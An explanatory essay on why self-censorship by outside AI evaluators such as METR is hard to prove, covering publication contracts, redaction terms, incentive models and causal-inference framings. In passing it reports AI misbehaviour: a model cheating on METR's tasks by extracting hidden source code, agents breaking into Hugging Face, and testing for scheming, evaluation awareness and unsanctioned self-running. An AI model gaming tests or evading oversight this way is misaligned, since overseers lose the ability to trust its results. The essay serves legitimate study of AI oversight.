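# Why self-censorship by AI evaluators is so hard to prove

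## How outsiders test AI models and what they are allowed to publish

Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their time. The developers that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, breaking into a computer network, or deceiving the people supervising them. Outside organisations, called evaluators, also test some of these models or review the developers' safety claims. OpenAI has let evaluators test early versions of its models before release since GPT-4, which came out in 2023, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

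Developers have an interest in favourable findings about their own products, which is why people want outside evaluations. But evaluators need the developer's continued permission, models or information to do their work, a condition referred to here as access dependence. Critics suspect that it leads evaluators to leave out, tone down or avoid looking for adverse findings, meaning results or judgements that reflect badly on a model or its developer. Testing that suspicion first requires knowing what evaluators do and what their contracts let them say about it.

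### The evaluators and what they need

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit whose best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task an AI agent completes successfully half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a human. To estimate it, METR times human contractors on a set of software tasks, has the agent attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human working time. In November 2025, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR uses such numbers especially to judge the danger of AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold and of AI that can acquire resources and keep itself running without human help.

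Apollo Research tests models for deception, scheming and evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises a test and may behave better than it otherwise would. SecureBio tests whether models give useful help with dangerous biology. Transluce has published work on how chatbots behave around mental health. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-5's cyber, biological and chemical capabilities and tried to break through its safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that scores AI companies on safety.

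All of them could wait for a model's release and buy access like any customer, but they would learn less, and later. The released version refuses dangerous requests, so an evaluator needs a version without those refusals to find out what the model could do for someone who had got round them. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often keep the raw text private. Apollo Research (2026) described monitoring that text as a primary method for detecting evaluation awareness, available only when a developer chooses to provide the text.

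Testers also rely on information that testing cannot supply. METR's conclusions about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max rested partly on OpenAI's assurances that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, that OpenAI knew of no evidence contradicting METR's core results, and that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. (The field uses "elicitation" to mean such techniques together with the tools, prompts, computing budget and time that a tester puts in.) METR said that it had not verified these assurances and was assuming they were true.

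OpenAI also offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in credits for using its models. Some decline, and no payment depends on the results. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and says the support these companies have provided includes access and free usage. Smaller evaluators can depend on AI companies for money. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, treats this as an inherent conflict of interest.

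### Where a finding can disappear

Even when an evaluator could discover an alarming capability in a new model, many things have to go right before the public reads about it.

An evaluator can censor itself by not running a test. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not cover sabotage by AI models inside the developer's own labs, a danger METR had assessed for GPT-5 earlier the same year. METR explained that it had found it harder to decide which kinds of sabotage to cover, and that a convincing assessment might require much deeper collaboration with the developer. This is a good reason, but an evaluator that had decided the subject was unwelcome might give the same one, and a reader of the report could not tell the difference. Nothing suggests that METR had decided this. METR disclosed the omission, and readers have even less to go on when an evaluator doesn't mention the tests it skipped.

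An evaluator may also run a test and never write up the result. Outsiders would have trouble noticing, because they often do not know that a test took place. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know what a non-public model can do, when the evaluation will happen and which developer is behind it, and they refer to the work by codename. These precautions against leaks are sensible, but they also prevent outsiders from counting the tests and comparing the total with the number of reports.

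Evaluators can soften their wording between the first draft and the last. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that METR had made minor changes after Anthropic commented on the draft, and that none of its conclusions had changed. Readers therefore know that an exchange happened, but this kind of disclosure would not show whether a writer had toned down a sentence before Anthropic saw any draft.

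Before a report is published, the developer can delete material from it. Anthropic did this with its own sabotage risk report in 2025. METR read the drafts with and without the deletions and judged the deletions justified on balance (METR, 2025). A developer can also cut passages from an evaluator's report, usually without a second evaluator to check the cuts.

The developer can also prevent publication by refusing to approve it, where it has that right, or by ending the arrangement before there is anything to publish. Critics such as Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argue that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it whenever it likes.

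### What counts as self-censorship

Self-censorship is an evaluator's own decision to omit, soften or not look for an adverse finding because of how the developer may react. It is hard to prove mostly because the evaluator's reason is hard to establish. The same gap in a report can have quite different causes, only some of which count as self-censorship.

Company redaction is the removal, at the developer's request, of material that the evaluator wanted to publish in a report. The distinction between redaction and self-censorship is less clear when an evaluator leaves out a passage because they expect the developer to redact it. By the definition above, this is self-censorship, even if the developer would have removed the passage.

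Readers can easily mistake ordinary scientific caution for softness, as METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows. The model cheated on METR's tasks more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR declined to treat any of these figures as a robust measurement and concluded, partly from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. A suspicious reader might think METR was backing away from an alarming number, but such a wide interval is also a statistical reason for caution. In METR's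 favor, it published all three figures, so readers can judge them for themselves.

Evaluators are justified in withholding details that would help someone do harm. SecureBio withholds material that would be dangerous to spread. To decide what qualifies, it checks a list of subjects that models should refuse, consults academics, civil society and governments, or does both. It does this to protect the public, not to spare the developer's feelings. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a paragraph was left out of a biology report for safety or for some other reason.

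### The terms of publication, from strict to loose

Contracts determine which of these losses a developer can impose on its own. The terms differ considerably between companies, and they changed quickly in the autumn of 2026.

Under the strictest arrangements, the evaluator does not write the report. In late 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind did not name its outside testers. The testers chose their own methods and handed over their analyses and raw data, and the company's own experts then rated the severity of the findings and wrote the reports. OpenAI similarly published excerpts from evaluators' work in its system cards, the documents that accompany a new model, and had the final say over what went into them.

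In a slightly looser arrangement, the evaluator writes its own report, but the developer must approve it. OpenAI has worked this way with METR. OpenAI lists METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 among the works published after its review. METR's reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol both open with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team required review and approval.

Accounts differ on how much power this review gives OpenAI. OpenAI describes it as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy. In the GPT-5.6 Sol report, METR described an informal understanding that OpenAI was checking for confidential material and not judging conclusions about risk, and said it had changed no conclusion, takeaway or tone as a result. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 are broader. They require an evaluator to submit its work for written approval before any publication,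 set no limit on the grounds for refusal, and define "Confidential Information" to include the outputs of unreleased models and whatever the evaluator discovered by using them. The terms of the agreement are also confidential. METR told readers not to treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

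Anthropic had comparable power over the METR review by Jurkovic and colleagues, published on 20 October 2026. It could redact any part or veto the whole, but it redacted nothing. Those terms were already being replaced. On 15 October, Anthropic had announced that it was giving a METR team access close to an employee's, which makes METR an embedded evaluator there. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the team of six could publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto. Anthropic could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic justified secrecy by saying that some safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing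 power and training.

The first results came on 5 November. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. This is better than a veto because readers get the conclusion and can learn that material is missing. But they still cannot check a conclusion if its evidence was redacted, and "any non-public information" is a broad category because nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public.

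Apollo Research got narrower redaction terms from OpenAI in the same month. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators (Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models). Apollo is to have six people inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms as Apollo announced them. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, even of the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI can therefore keep some information unpublished by declining to attest to it, but Apollo may report the refusal and how it limits the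 conclusions.

Under the least restrictive terms, an evaluator can publish without the developer's permission once the model is on sale. The Future of Life Institute recorded this right at OpenAI in late 2025, for evaluators who test the released model independently, and at the Chinese developer Z.ai. The excerpts from OpenAI's contract exempt only results from the version that the public can use, and they define a non-public model to include individual "versions and snapshots". The contract therefore appears to leave OpenAI in control, even after release, of findings that an evaluator could get only through privileged access. METR had such access to GPT-5.6 Sol when it tested a "railfree" version and read the raw reasoning.

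### Why an evaluator might hold back anyway

These terms all limit what a developer may do to a report, but they don't cover changes an evaluator makes to its own report beforehand. If anything, loosening the terms shifts attention to self-censorship, because a developer that has given up its veto can still decline to invite back an evaluator whose criticism it dislikes.

Economists would describe the situation as a repeated game: the same parties deal with each other again and again, and each weighs how today's move will affect tomorrow's treatment. An evaluator with an adverse finding can print it at full strength or soften it. Let *p* be the extra risk, as the evaluator sees it, that a harsh report will cost it future access, and *A* the worth of that access. Let *q* be the chance that outsiders discover the softening, *C* the worth of the credibility it would then lose, and *h* whatever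 value the evaluator puts on telling the public the truth now. Softening pays when

*p* × *A* > *q* × *C* + *h*.

For an evaluator who values access and credibility equally and is indifferent to the truth (so *h* is zero), a 5 per cent risk of losing access outweighs a 2 per cent risk of exposure. These figures are invented, but the inequality shows two things that are missing from the usual argument. First, *p* is the risk the evaluator believes it faces, so it may fear losing access even if the developer has never threatened anyone or intended to. The absence of threats is therefore weak evidence that no one is holding back. Second, *q* is small where outsiders cannot repeat the test, which is where access was most privileged.

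Evaluators also have several reasons not to censor themselves. Developers bring in evaluators largely to gain credibility, and an evaluator known for leniency can offer little of it, so losing *C* would also reduce *A*. An evaluator that works with five companies can withstand a dispute with one. And people tend to take up this work because they think the risks are serious, which makes *h* large.

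At least one case counts against the simple version of the critics' argument, that evaluators lose access if they criticize a developer harshly. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks of automated AI research and wrote that it did not adequately support its conclusion, citing problems that included sample size and the framing of a staff survey. Five months later Anthropic let METR into its offices. In the November review METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in question had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR did not lose its access to Anthropic over its harsh criticism, but we can't tell from this episode whether it would have been harsher with nothing at stake.

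The critic Gyges started from personal ties rather than access to models, quoting METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Such ties could bias a report even if the evaluators did not fear the developer's reaction. That bias would be a real fault, but not self-censorship. A commenter on *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, thought that arguing from who knows whom was not very fruitful. The commenter thought another of the essay's points was much stronger, that people at evaluation organisations worry about losing access to models if they speak out.

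### AEF-1 and the next invitation

Evaluators have tried to agree among themselves on better terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association whose members include SecureBio, wrote AEF-1, a standard of about 19 pages that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluation. The developer must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially, and the evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest, keep control of its own analysis and describe its methods openly. SecureBio, METR and Transluce have used the standard. Under SecureBio's published rules, developers see a report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they may not redact results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. If SecureBio redacts anything, it states whether the cuts materially affect its conclusions.

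On 18 September 2026, days after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to embed evaluators, the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The signatories ask for five things: evaluators independent of the companies, several of them with differing expertise, openness about methods and terms, protection from retaliation over unflattering conclusions, and access equal to that of highly privileged employees. They would permit redaction only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security. Anthropic's right in November to redact any non-public information was much broader. Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's agreements of 16 November but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman,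 OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, published on 3 December, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) goes through the AEF-1 standard clause by clause and argues that it has many gaps. Its checklist covers whether staff work for the developer at the time of the evaluation, but not whether they recently left it or are discussing a job there. One member of METR's team assessing Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, and the checklist answer was still "No". METR disclosed the talks in its own report, which is Bak-Coleman's source, though the form did not require it to. Scientific journals cover a longer period; one that he cites counts any competing interest from the previous 48 months.

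A longer form would close loopholes of that sort, but it would not resolve his objection about future access. He argues that AEF-1 cannot address how the prospect of future access can influence present evaluations. He imagines an evaluator who worries that anything short of a glowing report will mean no job offer and no second invitation, and so writes a favourable one. No prompt in the checklist would catch this evaluator, and it is hard to see what prompt could. Only some evaluators have a shareholding or a past job to declare, but every evaluator that wants to go on working hopes for the next invitation, so declaring that hope would tell a reader nothing.

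People involved in the Forum had pointed Bak-Coleman to AEF-1 in reply to an earlier post of his, but AEF-1 does not answer this objection. The September letter comes closer to answering it, because its signatories ask for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues when the findings are unwelcome. Steady funding would make losing a developer's favour less harmful to an evaluator. However, the signatories do not ask developers to readmit evaluators who have embarrassed them. The European Union's Code of Practice also partly answers the objection. Developers that sign it must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models and must give them adequate access, unless the model is already proven comparably safe or no evaluator can be found after reasonable efforts. A developer could still meet that duty while choosing a different evaluator next time.

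## Weigh what evaluators have admitted and what they have criticised

The most direct evidence that access dependence affects an evaluator's reports comes from METR. In February and March 2026, it ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to judge whether AI agents working inside those companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, and much non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company and published an industry-wide report in May. The second footnote of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how METR dealt with the companies during this work.

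### METR's footnote

METR writes in the footnote that it relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected both the pilot's design and smaller judgement calls. For example, any company could leave silently, for any reason, until it approved non-public information for the report. One judgement call was to set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. METR also says it sometimes left out unflattering information about a company that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. It says it still stands by its claims and conclusions.

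METR said it left out the unflattering claims because they were weak and beside the point. A reader who commented under the Substack version of the report summarised METR as having held them back to preserve working relationships, but METR didn't write that. Careful authors routinely delete weak, irrelevant claims, so if that was METR's whole reason, the omissions were editing rather than self-censorship.

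Still, METR put the sentence in a paragraph about its relationships with companies, presumably for a reason. Perhaps it would have printed a few marginal claims about a company whose goodwill it didn't need, but decided that they weren't worth a quarrel here. The qualification is also hard to rely on, because the people who decided which claims were solidly defensible also say that relationships affected their judgement calls. If wanting to stay on good terms led them to demand more proof for unflattering claims than for flattering ones, some claims would have failed the test for that reason, and the staff might sincerely have thought them weak. It would help to know whether METR also dropped flattering claims that were equally hard to defend, but the footnote doesn't cover this.

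METR's statement about redactions is a clearer admission, because METR gives its relationships with the companies as the reason it chose not to contest some of the cuts they requested. Readers had little chance of noticing these cuts. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it calls a subjective judgement, and it says that a number of interesting supporting details were removed without any note. At the top of the report, METR states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Both statements can be true, but someone who read only the one at the top would not guess that METR had been selective about which cuts to contest.

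The missing comparisons may matter more to the public than the missing claims. METR had looked inside four competing companies over the same few weeks, which hardly anyone else has been able to do, and readers might reasonably want to know which had the worst safeguards. The footnote doesn't distinguish between scientific and diplomatic reasons for not ranking them. The scientific reason may have been a good one, since a ranking could mislead if the companies shared different things. The obvious diplomatic reason is that METR was tentatively planning to repeat the exercise in late 2026, and the company ranked last might not have taken part again.

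METR's pilot agreements gave the companies no right to approve the industry-wide report. They saw a nearly final draft a week before publication, as notice, and METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response. The footnote is therefore evidence that an evaluator can remain cautious even after a developer has given up its right of approval, at least while the developer still controls the non-public information and the next round.

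METR's footnote is limited as proof of self-censorship in general, because METR does not say how many claims it left out, which companies they concerned, or what they were. Its wording would fit two trivial omissions or forty that together gave a different picture of one company. METR's assurance that it stands by its conclusions is some evidence for them, because its staff know what they left out, but they are vouching for their own judgement. The footnote does establish that an evaluator left out unflattering claims during a project in which, by its own account, it was also looking after its relationships. The admission is credible because METR had nothing obvious to gain from inventing it.

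METR's footnote disclosing its staff's social ties does not show that METR is worse in this respect than evaluators that have published no such footnote. Gyges praised METR's candour, then used the disclosure to argue that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside from an audit. That argument may be right, but an evaluator watching this exchange would learn that it can avoid giving critics something to quote by keeping quiet.

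### What OpenAI removed from the GPT-5 report

METR has also described what a developer cut. In comments on the forum LessWrong, METR's Lucas Sato listed the redactions from its August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5. They were further details and exact wording from the "assurance checklist", longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI on 1 August. Sato wrote that none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that a review by OpenAI was reasonable for a public document of this kind.

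This is decent evidence about the effect of OpenAI's review. METR's staff could compare the text before and after the review, and a list of the cuts is more useful than a bare assurance. Readers can see, for instance, that they lost some raw material they might have used to form their own view of the model's reasoning. However, Sato's statement, like the assurance that Jurkovic and colleagues gave about their October 2026 text, can't reveal anything that METR toned down before the developer saw a draft.

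### Criticism that METR published anyway

Against these admissions stands the criticism that METR did publish, about a developer on which it depended for information.

METR's May 2026 review examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, carried a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR considered the sample too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor, and its earlier research had found that people have trouble giving calibrated answers to such surveys. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. Finally, METR thought the argument overlooked the chance that AI could substantially speed up AI research well before fully automating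 it.

METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence that had come in since the model's release, namely METR's own evaluations and the lack of any public report of Opus 4.6 automating a key field. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence and that it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

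The two documents of November 2026 came out of much closer contact. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal performance data, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica gives a benchmark range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis, and a figure of 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

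The most awkward part for Anthropic was a comparison between its public and private reports, which nobody outside could have made. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up of its research from AI, but one that had not yet reached a factor of two. In the private version, which METR read, the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In the companion review, METR judged that a crossing of the company's early warning threshold was plausible.

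An evaluator that avoided everything a developer might dislike would not have published the comparison with the private report. The headline about speed is weaker evidence of boldness, because Anthropic's leaders were already saying similar things and the evaluator risked little by publishing it. Brinsa notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had in September named AI's growing role in building the next AI as his first concern, and that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

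In both May and November, METR criticised how Anthropic argued and reported, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. An evaluator that wanted to look independent without causing serious trouble would do this, but so would an honest evaluator if the risk was low and the arguments for it were sloppy.

Published evidence would help readers choose between these accounts, but they got rather little of it in November. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This matters for anyone looking for self-censorship,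 because a wish to please can most easily influence an evaluator's conclusions when the evidence is ambiguous, and outsiders can't see the ambiguous evidence here.

Cotra (2026), a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, had described the danger some weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argued that outside scientists will generally have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but should not have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, she argued, outsiders can tell which evaluators are competent, and developers will find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly ones. METR came closer to this openness in its August investigation of OpenAI's agents breaking into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Cotra thought a careful reader's interpretation of that report would be about as good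 as her own. For the Anthropic assessment, METR conceded that readers had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Cotra as saying that, from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's safety policy, Anthropic appears to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. METR's official wording was milder, but it concerned the models of mid-July, and Cotra was writing in November. The METR team was also not unanimous about the pace, and text that several people must all accept tends to be milder than what any one of them would write alone. Gaps between personal and official wording are worth collecting as evidence, but it would take many of them, about the same question at the same date, to make a case for self-censorship.

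### How much some criticism proves

Published criticism of this kind, which people who defend evaluators often cite, is weak evidence that an evaluator withholds nothing. Suppose an evaluator makes five adverse findings about a model. If it withholds none of them, the public is certain to see some criticism. If it withholds each one with a probability of 30 per cent, independently of the others, the chance that all five are withheld is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 per cent, so the public still sees at least one 99.8 per cent of the time.

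Finding some criticism in a report is therefore very weak evidence that the evaluator isn't withholding other findings. A reader who initially thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the evaluator was withholding findings should lower that only to 49.9 per cent. Yet an evaluator of that kind suppresses 1.5 findings on average, and at least one 83 per cent of the time.

Repeating the calculation for heavier withholding shows how much an evaluator must withhold before its published criticism counts as evidence. The last column again starts by treating this evaluator and one that withholds nothing as equally likely.

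| Chance of withholding each finding | Average number withheld, out of five | Chance that the public sees at least one | Suspicion after seeing criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.5 | 99.8% | 49.9% |
| 60% | 3 | 92.2% | 48.0% |
| 90% | 4.5 | 41.0% | 29.1% |
| 100% | 5 | 0% | 0% |

The May and November reviews rule out an evaluator that suppresses everything, and they are some evidence against one that suppresses nearly everything. But they are little evidence against critics' usual suspicion that evaluators occasionally hold back.

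Outsiders see the published findings but don't know how many there were in total. Knowing the total would change the estimate a great deal. If readers knew there were five findings and saw all five in print, they could lower the probability that the evaluator withholds findings from 50 per cent to 14, because an evaluator that withholds each finding 30 per cent of the time would publish all five only 17 per cent of the time. If only four appeared, readers would know that one was missing, but not whether the evaluator or the developer had removed it.

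The example is also too optimistic, because evaluators don't withhold findings at random. An evaluator that feared a developer would publish the mild findings and hesitate over the damaging one. If it always published four small complaints and always withheld a fifth, serious finding, criticism would appear every time, just as it would from an honest evaluator. Readers therefore couldn't use the presence of criticism to tell the two apart.

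For that reason, the severity of a published criticism is better evidence about self-censorship than its existence. Almost any evaluator, frightened or not, would print a remark that a survey should have had a bigger sample, but a frightened one would be less likely to print the comparison of Anthropic's public and private wording. If an unafraid evaluator would have printed that comparison nine times out of ten, and a frightened one half as often, then a reader who started with a 50% suspicion that the evaluator was frightened should lower it to about one in three. Those numbers are guesses, and someone who thinks Anthropic didn't much mind the comparison will choose numbers closer together and change their estimate less. But the disagreement is then about a specific question, how unwelcome the finding was.

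### Why silence is just as ambiguous

A report without any criticism can be very weak evidence of self-censorship. Suppose that half of all models have nothing wrong with them and the other half yield five adverse findings each. An evaluator that withholds nothing will publish an uncritical report 50 per cent of the time. One that withholds 30 per cent of its findings at random will do so 50.1 per cent of the time, because it will almost never withhold all five. An uncritical report should therefore raise the reader's suspicion by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

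The answer depends on how much there was to find. If each faulty model yields only one finding, the withholding evaluator publishes an uncritical report 65 per cent of the time and the honest one 50 per cent, so an uncritical report raises a 50 per cent suspicion to about 57 per cent. If the suspected evaluator never looks for trouble, all its reports are uncritical, and the suspicion rises to 67 per cent. But an evaluator that lacked the time or skill to find anything would publish the same uncritical reports even if it gave no thought to the developer's reaction.

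Real gaps in reports are no easier to interpret. During its autumn work at Anthropic, METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself, according to Brinsa. The team may have thought that records and interviews would answer its question better in 11 weeks, or it may have expected a refusal and preferred not to ask. Mowshowitz complains that the November assessment lacks its analysis of possible bottlenecks to further acceleration. Readers know that Anthropic redacted this analysis because METR was free to say that redactions had happened. METR itself left company comparisons out of the spring report, and readers know that only because METR said so in a footnote.

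## Define the report that would otherwise have been written

Anyone who says that METR went easy on Anthropic in November is comparing the published report with the one the same team would have written about the same models if Anthropic had had no way to make things harder for METR afterwards. Nobody has that second report, and even METR's staff may not know what it would have contained. Statisticians have a standard notation for comparisons with something that did not happen. It can't supply the missing report, but people who use it have to specify what they think is missing.

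### Two possible reports, only one of them written

The notation belongs to the potential-outcomes framework. Jerzy Neyman introduced it for randomised experiments in 1923, and Donald Rubin extended it to other kinds of data in 1974, as *Causal Inference* (2025) recounts. Each pairing of an evaluator and a model has two possible reports. Y(dependent) is the report the evaluator writes when it needs the developer's goodwill, and Y(independent) is the one it would write if it didn't. Y can stand for any feature that a reader could score, such as 1 if the report contains an adverse finding and 0 if it doesn't. The effect of dependence is

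Y(independent) − Y(dependent).

With this scoring, an effect of 1 means dependence kept an adverse finding from the public, 0 means it made no difference, and −1 means it added an adverse finding.

An evaluator writes only one report, so nobody can compare it with the one they would have written if they didn't depend on the developer for access. In 1986 Paul Holland called this kind of problem the fundamental problem of causal inference. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) illustrates it with a table that has a row for each case and a column for each possible outcome, where researchers can see only half the entries. Researchers usually address the problem by studying many cases, as *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) explains. A drug trial can't show what would have happened to one patient without the drug, but it can compare patients who took the drug with patients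 who took a placebo. AI evaluation has few such comparison groups. Almost all evaluators with privileged access have it because a developer chose to give it to them, so nearly every public report comes from an evaluator who depends on a developer.

"Independent report" can also mean different things. An evaluator that bought the released model like any other customer would be independent, but with poorer access it would probably find less. Comparing its report with METR's would mostly show the effect of better access. To isolate the developer's influence, the critic has to imagine the same evaluator with the same access, staff, money and time, changing only the developer's power to reward or punish it. For example, a law might guarantee the evaluator's access whatever it wrote.

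The imagined law also needs a starting date. If the law took effect after the testing but before the writing, the evaluator could restore a finding or strengthen the wording, but could not run a test it had skipped. If the law took effect ten years earlier, the evaluator might have hired different people. For most accusations about a particular report, the sensible date is the day the evaluator began planning its tests.

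A table with two columns also works only if each evaluator responds solely to its own situation. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025) deals with cases where this condition fails, and AI evaluation may well be one of them. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November. If it dropped one after a harsh report, the other three might write more gently even though their own contracts hadn't changed. Each of the four can be dependent or independent, which makes 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and each evaluator could in principle write a different report under every one. A researcher might use the dropped evaluator's colleagues elsewhere as an independent comparison, but if the news had made them cautious too, the researcher would underestimate the effect.

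### Four effects that one accusation can mean

A claim that evaluators hold back may be about which tests they run, which results they include, how they word those results, or what they conclude. A researcher would need different records in each case to show what the evaluators would have done otherwise.

To detect self-censorship in the choice of tests, a researcher needs to know what tests the evaluator proposed, what access it asked for, and what the same people test when no developer can punish them. Published reports are almost useless for this, because an evaluator that skips a test has no result to leave out. To detect self-censorship in the reporting of results, a researcher needs the complete log of what the evaluator found, to compare with what it published. METR's footnote about unflattering claims concerns the reporting of results and doesn't show whether METR also avoided any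 tests.

Wording is the easiest of the four to study by experiment. One could give the same results to twenty writers and tell ten of them that the developer will decide whether to renew their access. Readers who don't know which writers were told this would then rate how severe each text sounds. Studying conclusions requires experts who want nothing from the developer and can study the same evidence as the evaluator. After Anthropic's redactions in November, an outside expert might have disagreed with METR only because they hadn't seen the evidence that persuaded it.

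An evaluator can do badly on one of these and perfectly on the rest. Suppose an evaluator would run 14 tests if it were independent, but skips the four most likely to embarrass the developer. It then publishes all ten results, words them bluntly and draws the right conclusion. A researcher with its log, drafts and evidence would find nothing wrong with its inclusion, wording or conclusions. Conversely, an evaluator might soften its adjectives to get a damning conclusion through a developer's review, and a researcher who studied only the adjectives would call it timid.

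Fear may not push all four in the same direction, since an evaluator that has already avoided the dangerous subjects can safely be blunt about the rest. So it is reasonable to suspect, but not safe to assume, that an evaluator frightened enough to soften its wording has also skipped tests.

### Why a leaked draft is not the missing report

Even a leaked first draft, which seems the closest thing to the counterfactual report, can omit findings that its author decided in advance to leave out. Suppose an evaluator would have reported six adverse findings if it were independent. Expecting trouble, its author includes four in the first draft, and three are published. The leak would reveal one missing finding, but dependence kept three from the public, including two that the author never wrote down.

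The draft can also make the effect look too large. Authors delete claims that turn out to be wrong, and an independent evaluator would have deleted those too. An author who expects to bargain with the developer might also add harsh passages to concede later. The gap between draft and report can therefore be larger or smaller than the effect of dependence. Comments in the margin would be more informative than the text itself. A note reading "true, but they would never have us back" would be close to direct evidence of why that one claim was deleted.

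### The same sentence from two authors

A cautious scientist might write "We did not find robust evidence that the model can do this" because the confidence interval is enormous. A frightened scientist with stronger evidence might write the same sentence because the developer is about to decide on next year's access. If both had been independent of the developer, the cautious scientist would have written the same sentence and the frightened one a harsher one. A reader can't tell which case applies by studying the published sentence more closely, because it doesn't show what its author would have written if independent.

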